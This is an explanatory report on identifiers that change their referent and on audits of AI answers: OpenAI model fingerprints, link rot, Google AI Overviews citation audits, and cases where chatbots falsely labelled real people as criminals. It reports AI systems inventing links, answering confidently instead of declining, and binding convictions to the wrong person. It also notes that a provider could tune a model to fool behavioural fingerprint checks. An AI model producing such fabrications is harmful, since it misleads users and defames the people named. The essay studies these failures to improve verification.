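OpenAI's API has offered a possible solution, a string called the system fingerprint that comes with each response. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) says the string identifies the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other settings. OpenAI expected its own updates to change the fingerprint perhaps "a few times a year".

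Ristea and Mavroudis tested the fingerprint between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent one fixed prompt to six model names in batches of 100, always with the same account and settings. This gave 11,600 observations per name, or 69,600 in total.

| Model name | Different fingerprints | Share of the commonest one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
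| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Developers and auditors widely treat the dated names, called snapshots, as fixed versions. Even for the most stable snapshot, two requests picked at random from the two months would have had different fingerprints at least 81% of the time. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names has a stable enough referent to support a claim.

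A changed fingerprint shows that something in OpenAI's systems differed between two requests, but not that the weights differed or that the answers would. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026 without changing its weights. A change like that could produce a new fingerprint and leave nearly every claim about the model's answers unaffected. Responses can also vary when the fingerprint and the other settings match, according to Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*.

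Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations, but they counted fingerprints without comparing answers. They have shown that the fingerprint can't confirm that a model is unchanged, but how often the models changed in ways that matter remains open.

The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI's documentation says the name points to, and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. A fingerprint can therefore help show which snapshot answered, but not whether that snapshot has changed since last month. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint field, and its newer interface omits it.

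A model can change in ways that matter while keeping its name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, kept the names, and advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Results from image tests run before the fix are still true of the earlier versions, but users can no longer access those versions.

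### Ministers, companies, drugs and web pages

The same definitions apply to ordinary claims.

| Identifier | What happens | Effect on a claim |
|---|---|---|
| "The current health minister" | Someone else takes office | A statement about the old minister now reads as one about the new minister |
| "Twitter" | The company's owner renames the platform X | Both names lead to the same platform, but a search for one may miss evidence filed under the other |
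| "Ozempic" and "Wegovy" | One manufacturer sells the drug semaglutide under both names | Evidence about the substance applies to both, but evidence about one product's dose may not |
| The address of a newspaper report | An editor corrects the report | The link still works, but the page may no longer support the claim |

The renamed platform still fits the definition of stability as long as its old name still refers to the same thing. The two drug names have one referent if the claim is about the substance, and two if it is about the product.

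The formula for the confidence ceiling also covers changes over time, with b as the probability that the name still has its old referent. Suppose an article from 18 months ago reports that the health minister has a law degree, and that the office changes hands with a probability of 20% a year. The chance that the same person still holds it is 0.8^1.5, or about 0.72. If the article is 98% reliable and 30% of likely successors have law degrees, the ceiling for "the health minister has a law degree" is

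0.72 × 0.98 + 0.28 × 0.3 ≈ 0.79

(These figures are invented too.) Looking up who holds the office today would remove most of the doubt.

### Pages that vanish or change

*Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024) distinguishes link rot, when a web address no longer works, from content drift, when it leads to different content. Content drift is more dangerous because readers notice a broken link but may not notice that the content has changed.

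For *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) tried in October 2023 to open nearly a million pages that a web archive had collected between 2013 and 2023. A quarter were gone, including 38% of those from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. On Wikipedia, 11% of the links in reference sections were dead. These figures are conservative because the researchers counted only definite errors and ignored pages whose content had changed.

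Content drift seems to be much more common. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel et al., 2016) compared web pages cited in academic papers with archived copies from around the time of publication, and found that the text had changed for over 75% of the references compared. Not every change affects the cited passage, so the share of citations that lost their support is probably lower. The comparison covered only the roughly 30% of references for which an archive held a copy that reliably represented the page at publication. *Reference Rot Is Worse Than You Think* (2016) found that 52% of references with archived copies from both before and after publication had changed significantly between the two, so even the nearest archived copy may not be the version the author read.

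A dead link from an AI system may also point to a page that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked links from ten systems, most of which their developers have since replaced. Between 5% and 18% of the links were dead. The paper classified a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, had a copy, and as invented if it didn't. By this test, 3% to 13% of all links were invented.

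That may overstate how many links some systems invented. In the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), 16% of sampled pages were dead but archived, 18% were live but not archived, and 56% were both live and archived. The remaining 10% or so were dead and had no archived copy. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 6.6% of links were dead but archived. At the same ratio, about 4% would be links to real pages that died without a copy, which is more than the 3.5% classified as invented. Pages that AI systems cite are probably better archived than average, so some of those links may still be inventions. The evidence that GPT-4.1 invented links is much stronger, because none of its dead links had a copy.

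Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool for checking links, which cut the share of dead links in their answers to below 1%. But the tool tests only whether a page loads. If the newspaper had corrected "M. Keller" to "Martin Keller" after the system read the report, the link would pass, even though the page would now contradict the answer about Maria.

### Answers about the former holder

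AI assistants can also give outdated answers. RTHK's *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds* (2025) reports that when European broadcasters asked "Who is the Pope?", ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis, although he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

One possible explanation is that a model knows both the old and the new answer but favours the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 8,746 changes of office, such as a new head coach or head of government. Four small open models gave the former holder a higher probability than the successor in 53% to 54% of cases. Random guessing would give about 50%, so in many cases the models may have known little about either person.

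The researchers then kept only the cases where a model could produce the successor's name when the question included a date. In 4% to 10% of these, the model preferred the former holder without a date and the successor with one. For this group, adding a phrase such as "As of 2024" to the question recovered the newer name 61% to 81% of the time. A high rate was likely because the group included only cases where a date had already changed the model's preference. Adding a date takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can't supply a name the model never learned.

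Telling a model today's date can change the year it states without changing the tense it uses. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested which year a model treats as the present by asking it for the year and by giving it openings such as "In 2021 there" to see when it switched from "was" to "is" or "will". Putting a chosen year in the prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but moved the switch in tense to that year in only 1.7%. A model might therefore give today's date correctly and still write about a past election as if it were coming up.

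A model can have the current document and still give an outdated answer. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two open models sets of four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When the set contained the current statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B, and every wrong answer was the outdated one.

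Age may not be the whole reason, because the statements were artificial and the outdated one often matched what the model had learned in training. In one example, the "current" author of *The Marriage of Figaro* was Thomas Kyd, and the "outdated" one was its real author, Pierre Beaumarchais. The effect might therefore be smaller for a private person like Maria Keller. Still, a system that has found both a conviction and a later acquittal should remove the conviction or mark it as outdated before the model writes an answer.

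Testers' reference data also go out of date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that about 75% of the company headquarters it audited in Wikidata, a public database of facts, were out of date. Roku, for example, was still listed in Los Gatos after its 2019 move to San Jose, so a test built on that entry would mark "San Jose" as wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that two question sets, Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, each gained over 1,000 citations in 2024, although nobody had systematically updated them.

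### Ways of fixing a reference

Programmers have dealt with this problem for decades. Git, a system for tracking versions of software, has three kinds of identifier. A commit hash is a short string calculated from the content, so different content gets a different hash, and a given hash always refers to the same version. A tag is a label that people can move but are supposed to leave in place. A branch is a name that follows the newest version by design.

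The remedies for other kinds of reference differ in the same way.

| Remedy | What it offers | What secures it | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash | Shows whether a file is exactly the one cited | Construction | Cheap, but someone must keep the file, and a trivial edit also changes the hash |
| DOI (digital object identifier) | Leads to a document even after it moves | A promise by publishers and a registry | Someone must update the address, and the document itself could change |
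| Archived copy | Shows a page as it was on a given date | A promise by the archive | Someone must save the page before it changes |
| Dated model name | Asks for one version of a model | A promise by the provider | Cheap, but users can't verify it, and the provider may retire the version |
| Behavioural fingerprint | Shows whether a model's outputs have shifted | Statistics | Hundreds of requests per check, and a provider could deceive it |
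| Attestation | Proves which model and settings produced an answer | Construction, if the provider set up the hardware honestly | Special hardware and the provider's cooperation |

For a web page, a hash and an archived copy work best together. The copy preserves what the author read, and the hash lets a reader check that nobody has altered the copy since. The system that answered the question about Maria Keller could save the newspaper report and its hash when it reads the page, instead of relying on an archive to have captured the page that day.

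A user can't hash a model that runs on someone else's computers, but can make a behavioural fingerprint of it by sending a fixed set of prompts many times, then compare the answers with earlier ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, by Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), uses 800 short requests for each fingerprint. In controlled tests, the method detected a new model, a new version, different serving software or lower numerical precision at the next check. A small change in the setting that controls randomness took 18 checks to detect.

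Unlike OpenAI's string, this method examines what the model writes. But a change in outputs doesn't necessarily affect a particular claim, and it may have a mundane cause. When the monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

Other comparisons of outputs suggest that different companies can serve different models under the same name. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models produced outputs that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released.

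A provider that knows the test prompts could tune a changed model to answer them as before. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly, but they accept that this can't prove a model's identity against a provider determined to deceive. With attestation, the provider runs the model inside protected hardware that signs each answer with a key tied to the exact weights and settings. This can prove the model's identity if the hardware is set up honestly. However, the signing and key management needed for commercial AI systems don't yet exist at scale, so behavioural tests are the practical choice for most outsiders today.

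### Names that ought to follow a changing thing

Making every name refer permanently to one thing would be a mistake. Someone who asks where to send a letter to the health minister wants whoever is in office now. OpenAI released the name chat-latest in May 2026 and had moved it to a newer model several times by late November, which is what developers who choose it want. A permanent link to an old court record would keep showing a conviction even after an appeal court overturned it. Ristea and Mavroudis agree, and treat how stable a name should be as a design choice that depends on what people use the name for.

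The objection is right about names, but a claim still needs evidence about everything its name will refer to. "The health minister must sign the budget" applies to every holder of the office, and a statute can support it. "The health minister has a law degree" is about one person, and her biography is no evidence that her successor has a law degree too. Both sentences use the same name, so the grammar doesn't show which kind of evidence each one needs.

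Questions are often ambiguous in the same way. *HoH* (2025) uses the term "present-anchored" for questions that ask for the latest answer without mentioning a date, such as "Who is the President of the USA?" A system can treat such a question as a request for current information and still include a date in its answer. The table shows how to state which reading of a claim is intended.

| Unclear claim | Fixed reading | Following reading |
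|---|---|---|
| "chat-latest refuses these requests" | "The model behind chat-latest on 24 November 2026 refused 98 of 100 requests" | "We repeat this test whenever OpenAI updates chat-latest; it refused 98 of 100 requests on 24 November 2026" |
| "The newspaper names the defendant as M. Keller" | "The version saved on 5 December 2026 names the defendant as M. Keller" | "The latest version names the defendant as M. Keller; last checked on 5 December 2026" |
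| "Maria Keller has no convictions" | "The register listed no convictions for her on 5 December 2026" | "The register lists no convictions for her; last checked on 5 December 2026, with a new check due each month" |

The reading that tracks changes in the register is more useful to a landlord who wants to know about Maria Keller's record today, but it requires someone to check the register again. If nobody will, the system should give the fixed reading.

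## Audits of search engines and assistants in use

A figure for how often Google's AI answers are wrong also needs a date, because the answers change. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) repeated many searches on later days in spring 2026. When Google gave an AI answer both times, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of comparisons and the list of cited pages in 0.24%. An audit of such a product can only describe the answers the product gave to certain questions in certain weeks, but it is more direct evidence of what users read than a laboratory test is.

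The best-studied product is AI Overviews, the answers with links that Google places above its ordinary search results. Google says 2.5 billion people use them each month. Three audits in 2026 examined whether the linked pages support the answers, and their headline figures look very different.

### Three audits of AI Overviews

Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States. Google answered 7,583 of them (13.7%) with an overview. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 atomic claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages.

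| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*. A cited page confirms it. |
| Vague support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. The pages give that time for 2025, and a typical length for the ceremony. |
| Conflicting pages | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. One page dates it to 2023 and another to 2024. |
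| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. A cited page describes a flyby without an orbit. |
| Not addressed | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. No cited page mentions AXS. |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported, with 4.1% in conflict with a cited page and 7.0% not addressed (the figures are rounded). The other 89% may include some binding errors. In the Oscars example, evidence about one year's ceremony helped a claim about the next year's ceremony to pass. A newspaper report on "M. Keller" might similarly pass as vague support for a claim about Maria Keller.

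In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions come from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark for which physicians listed what a good answer to each question should contain and which claims it should avoid. Google produced an overview for 96.4% of them. Of the 24,060 statements in these overviews, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Agnoli and colleagues could compare another 12,175 statements with the pages cited for them. Their checker found support for 47.1% of these, and they estimate the true share at 56.7% after correcting for the checker's mistakes. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

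Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, carried out the third audit at the request of the *New York Times*. It used SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. In early 2026, 91% of the overviews it could assess contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their citations. So about 57% of the correct overviews included at least one claim that the citations didn't support. The citations supported 67% of individual claims.

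A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for and that some of its answers are wrong. Google prefers its own fact-checked version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two sets, which is a decent reply to the complaint about wrong answers. Errors in the answer key could affect both the 91% and the 39%, but not the 67%, because judging whether a page supports a claim doesn't require an answer key. Oumi's reply doesn't address the complaint about realism. Trending searches are closer to ordinary use, although half of those in Xu and colleagues' sample were about sport.

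### Why the figures differ

Much of the contrast between "11%" and "more than half" comes from what the auditors counted. Xu and colleagues' headline figure is a share of claims, and Oumi's is a share of answers. If each claim has an 11% chance of lacking support, and the errors are independent, the chance that all the claims in a six-claim answer have support is

0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50

So about half of such answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. The overviews in Xu and colleagues' audit were longer, averaging 12.9 claims. By the same calculation, about 22% of overviews with 13 claims would be fully supported, but 41.9% of the audited overviews were. One reason is that their length varied, and short answers have fewer chances to go wrong. Errors also seem to cluster, since 205 overviews had support for fewer than half of their claims.

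In one audit, 58% of the overviews contained something unsupported, as did 56% to 58% of the correct overviews in the other.

The shares of individual claims or statements with support still range from 57% to 89%, and the methods behind them differ in several ways.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues | Oumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Health questions from a benchmark | Difficult factual questions |
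| Unit | One fact | One paragraph or bullet point | One claim |
| Where support may come from | Any readable page the overview cites | Only the pages cited for that statement | Only the extracts that the links point to |
| If a page is unreadable | The claim may count as unsupported | The statement is set aside unless another page supports it | The whole overview is left out |
| Share with support | 89.0% | 47.1% (56.7% corrected) | 67% |

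The third row probably matters a lot. Suppose an overview says that Maria Keller lost her licence and cites the court register, but the information is in the accountants' directory, which the overview cites for a different sentence. Xu and colleagues would count the sentence about Keller as supported. Agnoli and colleagues would not, and Oumi would also require the information to be in the exact extract behind the link. Agnoli and colleagues' rule matches what a reader finds after clicking the link beside the sentence, while Xu and colleagues' rule suits someone who wants to know whether any of the cited pages support the claim.

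The subject of the questions explains less of the gap than one might expect. Health was the best category in Xu and colleagues' audit, with support for 94.8% of claims, though it contained only 74 overviews. HealthBench questions are long, averaging 44 words, but when Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the shorter single questions, the uncorrected share rose only from 47.1% to 49.9%. The share fell from 52.2% for the least complex questions to 46.3% for the most complex. These differences are much smaller than the gap of more than 30 points.

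#### Pages that the auditors couldn't read

Xu and colleagues didn't collect the text of social media and video pages, so their checker would usually have labelled a fact taken from a YouTube video "not addressed". They therefore calculated a best case in which these unread pages supported every contradicted or unaddressed claim in any overview that cited at least one of them. The share of unsupported claims would then fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

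A correct claim could also appear unsupported because the page had changed before the crawler reached it. For example, an overview might give the right temperature, but the weather site would show a new one by the time it was crawled. Only 48% of claims appeared to have support in the climate category, which consisted largely of weather searches.

In the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues set aside 2,618 statements because at least one cited page was unreadable and the others gave no support. The uncorrected share of supported statements, 47.1%, would rise to 56% if the unread pages supported all of these statements and fall to 39% if they supported none.

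#### Mistakes by the checkers

Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a checker that Oumi developed, and had people judge 100 statements to test it. The people found support for 67 of them, and HallOumi recognised 51 of those (76.1%). It also wrongly passed three of the other 33 (9.1%). If s is the true share of statements with support, HallOumi's result should be

0.471 = 0.761 × s + 0.091 × (1 − s)

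Solving for s gives 56.7%. Because the test had only 100 statements, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%. Oumi's audit used a newer version of the same checker, so the two audits aren't entirely independent.

Grok did better in Xu and colleagues' test, where its labels matched those of human annotators in 98 of 100 cases. But the test used 20 claims for each of the five labels, so it included only 20 of the 82,933 claims that Grok had labelled as clearly supported. One of those 20 labels overstated the support. If 5% of all the "clear" claims lacked support, the unsupported share would be about 15% instead of 11%. However, the annotators may only have preferred the label "vague", which would leave the unsupported share unchanged. In a separate test of how Grok split the overviews, it missed about one fact in six, and nobody checked the missed facts against the pages.

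All three audits therefore have errors large enough to matter, and the overviews may also have changed between spring and September. Running two of the methods on the same overviews would be the simplest way to find out how much of the remaining gap is real.

### Do overviews cite better pages?

The two academic audits appear to contradict each other on the credibility of sources. Xu and colleagues found that overviews cite sites that are more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page, while Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cite slightly worse pages.

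The audits measured different things. Xu and colleagues scored whole websites from 0 to 1 with an index that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook 0.407. The average was 0.732 for the overviews' sources and 0.611 for the first page of results. Agnoli and colleagues scored individual pages on six yes-or-no criteria from two established checklists for medical websites, including whether a page names a qualified author, lists its references, discloses funding and shows a date. Ordinary results did better on four of the six, but the largest difference was only 0.19 standard deviations.

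The choice of comparison seems to explain more than the choice of instrument. In Xu and colleagues' audit, social media and other unvetted user content made up 41% of all links on the first page but only 14% of the overviews' citations. When they compared the overviews with only the top one, three or five links, the overviews had the larger share. Agnoli and colleagues used only the top five because research on search behaviour suggests that people seldom read further. Both audits therefore suggest that Google's highest-ranked results come from somewhat better sources than its overviews do, although the overviews draw on better sources than the first page as a whole.

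In the health audit, the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, accounted for 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the overviews' citations. Commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline had a larger share of the overviews' citations than of the ordinary results.

Neither instrument measures whether a page is right. A site's rating is the same for its careful and careless articles, and a bad health blog can have an author's name, a date and a list of references. Xu and colleagues also tried a measure based on how news sites link to one another, which showed no clear difference between overviews and ordinary results.

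### Source quality, support and accuracy

It would be convenient if good sources led to supported claims and supported claims were usually accurate. The audits found little sign of either.

Xu and colleagues report that the credibility of an overview's sources was largely independent of the share of its claims that had support. An overview can repeat an unreliable blog accurately and have every claim supported, or cite a Reuters article and add a detail that isn't in it. Google therefore can't remove unsupported claims just by citing better sites. Likewise, a reader who sees a link to the court register can tell that the source is good, but not that it supports the sentence about Maria Keller.

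The second, more troubling result is that better-supported overviews were not noticeably more accurate and complete. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade each overview against the physicians' lists. On average, the overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. The correlation between an overview's share of supported statements and its combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, and 0.06 for the shorter questions. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for overviews with them.

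Some of the errors were dangerous. In 2,065 cases the physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews in those cases made at least one such claim. The paper gives the example of advice to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

The result compares whole overviews rather than individual statements, so it doesn't show whether a supported statement is more likely to be true than an unsupported one. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost, and a support score doesn't measure omissions. The scores were also noisy, because most overviews had only a few checkable statements and HallOumi disagreed with people on 19 of the 100 test statements. That noise would hide a modest correlation if there were one. To settle the question, someone would have to judge the truth of each statement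 separately.

The result does rule out using an answer's support score as a measure of its quality. Oumi's comparison over time supports the same conclusion. When Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3, the overviews gave the right answer more often, but a larger share of their claims lacked support. One possible reason is that a more knowledgeable model can add true facts that its citations don't contain.

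Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write mainly from what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards (post-rationalization). None of the three audits can test either idea, because an auditor has only the question, the answer and the cited pages. A claim that appears on none of the cited pages may come from the model's training or from a page it didn't cite, or the model may have invented it. Oumi adds that outsiders don't know exactly what text Google gives Gemini for each overview.

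Testing whether a model used a page requires an experiment that removes or changes the page, and outsiders can do this only with pages they control. A BBC journalist did roughly this when he invented a hot dog championship on his own blog. The championship appeared nowhere else, so the products that repeated it must have got it from his post or from someone who had read it.

### Audits of answers about the news

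Two earlier audits tested chatbots on journalism, where a wrong citation can harm the publisher as well as the reader.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025) describes a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among the first three results, so the task was not especially hard.

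When the tools couldn't identify the article, they usually gave a wrong or speculative answer rather than declining to answer. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Some tools made up links or cited copies of an article on other sites, even when the publisher had a licensing deal with the AI company. Citing a copy is a milder fault than inventing a link, but it makes two copies harder to recognize as the same report. The test measures whether a tool can match a text to the right document, not whether the document supports an answer. Few people use a chatbot to find the source of a text they already have.

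*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested assistants in a way closer to ordinary use. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. Journalists then judged 2,709 answers.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
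|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raises the overall rate of significant sourcing problems to 31%. The other three assistants together had such problems in about 18% of answers. The category includes answers with no sources at all as well as answers their sources don't support, so the 31% isn't comparable with the 11% for AI Overviews.

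Gemini made several errors in one answer when Radio France asked it whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It presented a joke from a satirical radio segment as Radio France's reporting and altered the wording of the quotation. It also linked to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information in the answer.

The study's design may have encouraged this sort of mistake. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and an assistant that found nothing suitable from Radio France might still try to comply. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. But the journalists could recognise misuse of their own material better than most raters could.

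Sourcing aside, the assistants did worst on stories that were changing fast. Journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants declined to answer only 17 times across 3,113 questions, some of which individual broadcasters had added.

The share of answers in which BBC journalists found significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the later one. The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), an article from July, still gives the October 2025 figures. The companies have replaced their models since then, so 45% is not a reliable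 estimate of the current error rate.

### How often readers check

An answer can sound well sourced without including a link. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (November 2026) examined 368,644 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two public collections of conversations. They searched the answers for wording that invokes research, experts, reports or some other authority. Such wording appeared in 31.9% of the answers, about 24 times as often as a written web address (1.33%).

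The real gap is probably smaller. In a small sample of the matches checked by a person, about a third were not genuine attributions, which would lower the ratio to about 16 to 1. A more serious problem is that the collections may have lost links that users saw on the screen. Perplexity is known for citing its sources, yet only 0.5% of its answers in the data contain a written address. The ratio is therefore a better description of the saved conversations than of the products. Still, answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to contain a link (the correlation was 0.03), so a transparency score that rewards such wording would do little to favor answers with links.

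In 28.7% of the pairs in the same data, the user either asked for support, with a question such as "What is your source?", or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visible objection. Biswas and Lin couldn't see clicks, so they may have missed users who checked the claim elsewhere. They also counted asking a chatbot whether it is sure as checking, although this only sends the question back to the system that made the claim.

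There is little evidence on how often users click through to sources. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Self-reports aren't very reliable, and someone who sometimes clicks may still check very few claims. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Readers therefore opened fewer pages that they might have compared with the overview, but this result doesn't show how often they opened the overview's own citations.

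Most users don't seem to feel much need to check AI answers. In a nine-country survey described in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), 57% of people had seen or used an AI answer in a search engine during the past week. Of those who used AI for factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. But only 21% gave more reliable information as a reason for using AI, while 64% chose speed and ease. People who use AI to save time are unlikely to check its answers carefully.

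Even readers who click through to a source will usually miss the error if they check only one claim. If one of an overview's thirteen claims lacks support, a random check has a one in thirteen chance of finding it. It makes more sense to start with the claim that would do the most harm if false. In an answer about Maria Keller, that is the conviction, and checking it means confirming both that the page records a conviction and that it is hers.

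## Documented cases of wrong targets and missing sources

A linked page can record a real conviction that belongs to someone else. In December 2025 a Google AI Overview described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a convicted sex offender, and the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, cancelled his upcoming concert. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* lists the offences the overview attributed to him, including sexual assault and internet luring involving a child. MacIsaac says the material came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* reports that the other man was from Newfoundland, while MacIsaac is from Cape Breton in Nova Scotia.

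This was a binding failure, and the other man's first name would have revealed it. Canadian court reports normally give a first name, so Google's system probably had it. MacIsaac is also an award-winning musician, and if a court had convicted him of these offences, newspapers across Canada would have reported it under his full name. Finding no such report is therefore strong evidence against the claim, though it would be much weaker evidence if the claim were about a private accountant like Maria Keller.

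Google said in December that it uses such mistakes to improve its system. MacIsaac said at the time that the company had apologised (Lethbridge Herald, 2025), but he claimed in a lawsuit filed in Ontario in February 2026 that it hadn't. He asked for $1.5 million and argued that Google should be no less liable for its software than for a human spokesperson. He ended the case on 29 July without a public explanation (Ridder, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), so the court never ruled on that argument.

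### A reporter and the defendants he wrote about

In August 2024, the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see what it would say about his articles on culture. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that Copilot answered that he had been convicted of child abuse, had escaped from a psychiatric hospital and had exploited grieving women as an undertaker. Copilot also gave out his contact details, according to the AI Incident Database's *Martin Bernklau*. The real offenders were defendants in trials that Bernklau had reported on, as heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains.

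Bernklau's name appears on articles about these crimes because he wrote them, and no one else with his name was involved. A system that had read the articles would almost certainly have had the byline, which would have exposed the error. German newspapers often withhold a defendant's full name, so the reporter's may have been the only full name on the page. A checker that looked only for the name and the crime in the same article would have passed every accusation. It also has to establish the named person's role. Heise online warns that lawyers and judges could face the same problem as Bernklau.

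Microsoft managed to remove the answers only temporarily, and prosecutors declined to bring charges.

### An invented crime with true details

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons in December 2020, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year sentence. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, as ChatGPT wrote. The age gap it gave between the two boys was also close to the real one, according to the complaint that the privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed on his behalf. The Decoder reports that it is unclear where ChatGPT got these details.

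The reply cited no source, so there was no other man's record to compare with Holmen's. The absence of news coverage would have exposed the error. ChatGPT said the case had shocked Norway, so a search should have found many articles about it if it had happened. The version Holmen used apparently couldn't search the web. Later versions can, and ChatGPT no longer tells the story, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

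There was no evidence for the accusation, so confidence in it should have been no higher than the base rate, and very few fathers have murdered two of their children. The true details probably still made the story more believable. A neighbour who recognised the town and the three sons would correctly conclude that the reply was about this Holmen, and might then believe the rest, even though those details are hardly evidence of whether he killed anyone.

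noyb argues that OpenAI broke the accuracy rule in the GDPR, the European data protection law, which also applies in Norway. It wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and retrain the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen, and it suggests a fine. That order might be hard to carry out. In an earlier dispute over someone's date of birth, OpenAI said that it could block certain prompts but couldn't correct the data. The Irish regulator has since taken the lead in the Holmen case, which noyb still listed as pending 20 months after filing.

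### Footage with the wrong place or date

Pictures can be bound to the wrong event in much the same way. Google Lens searches for images similar to one the user supplies, and sometimes adds AI Overview. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes what happened when the British fact-checking organisation searched for stills from misleading videos that it had already investigated. For at least ten clips, the overview made false claims or failed to recognise that the footage wasn't genuine. In four cases it repeated the false caption from social media:

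| The overview's description | What Full Fact had found |
|---|---|
| People on the beach at Dover, England | A beach in Goa, India |
| The Air India plane that crashed in June 2025 | A plane leaving Heathrow in May 2024 |
| A mosque on fire in Barcelona | A fire in Indonesia |
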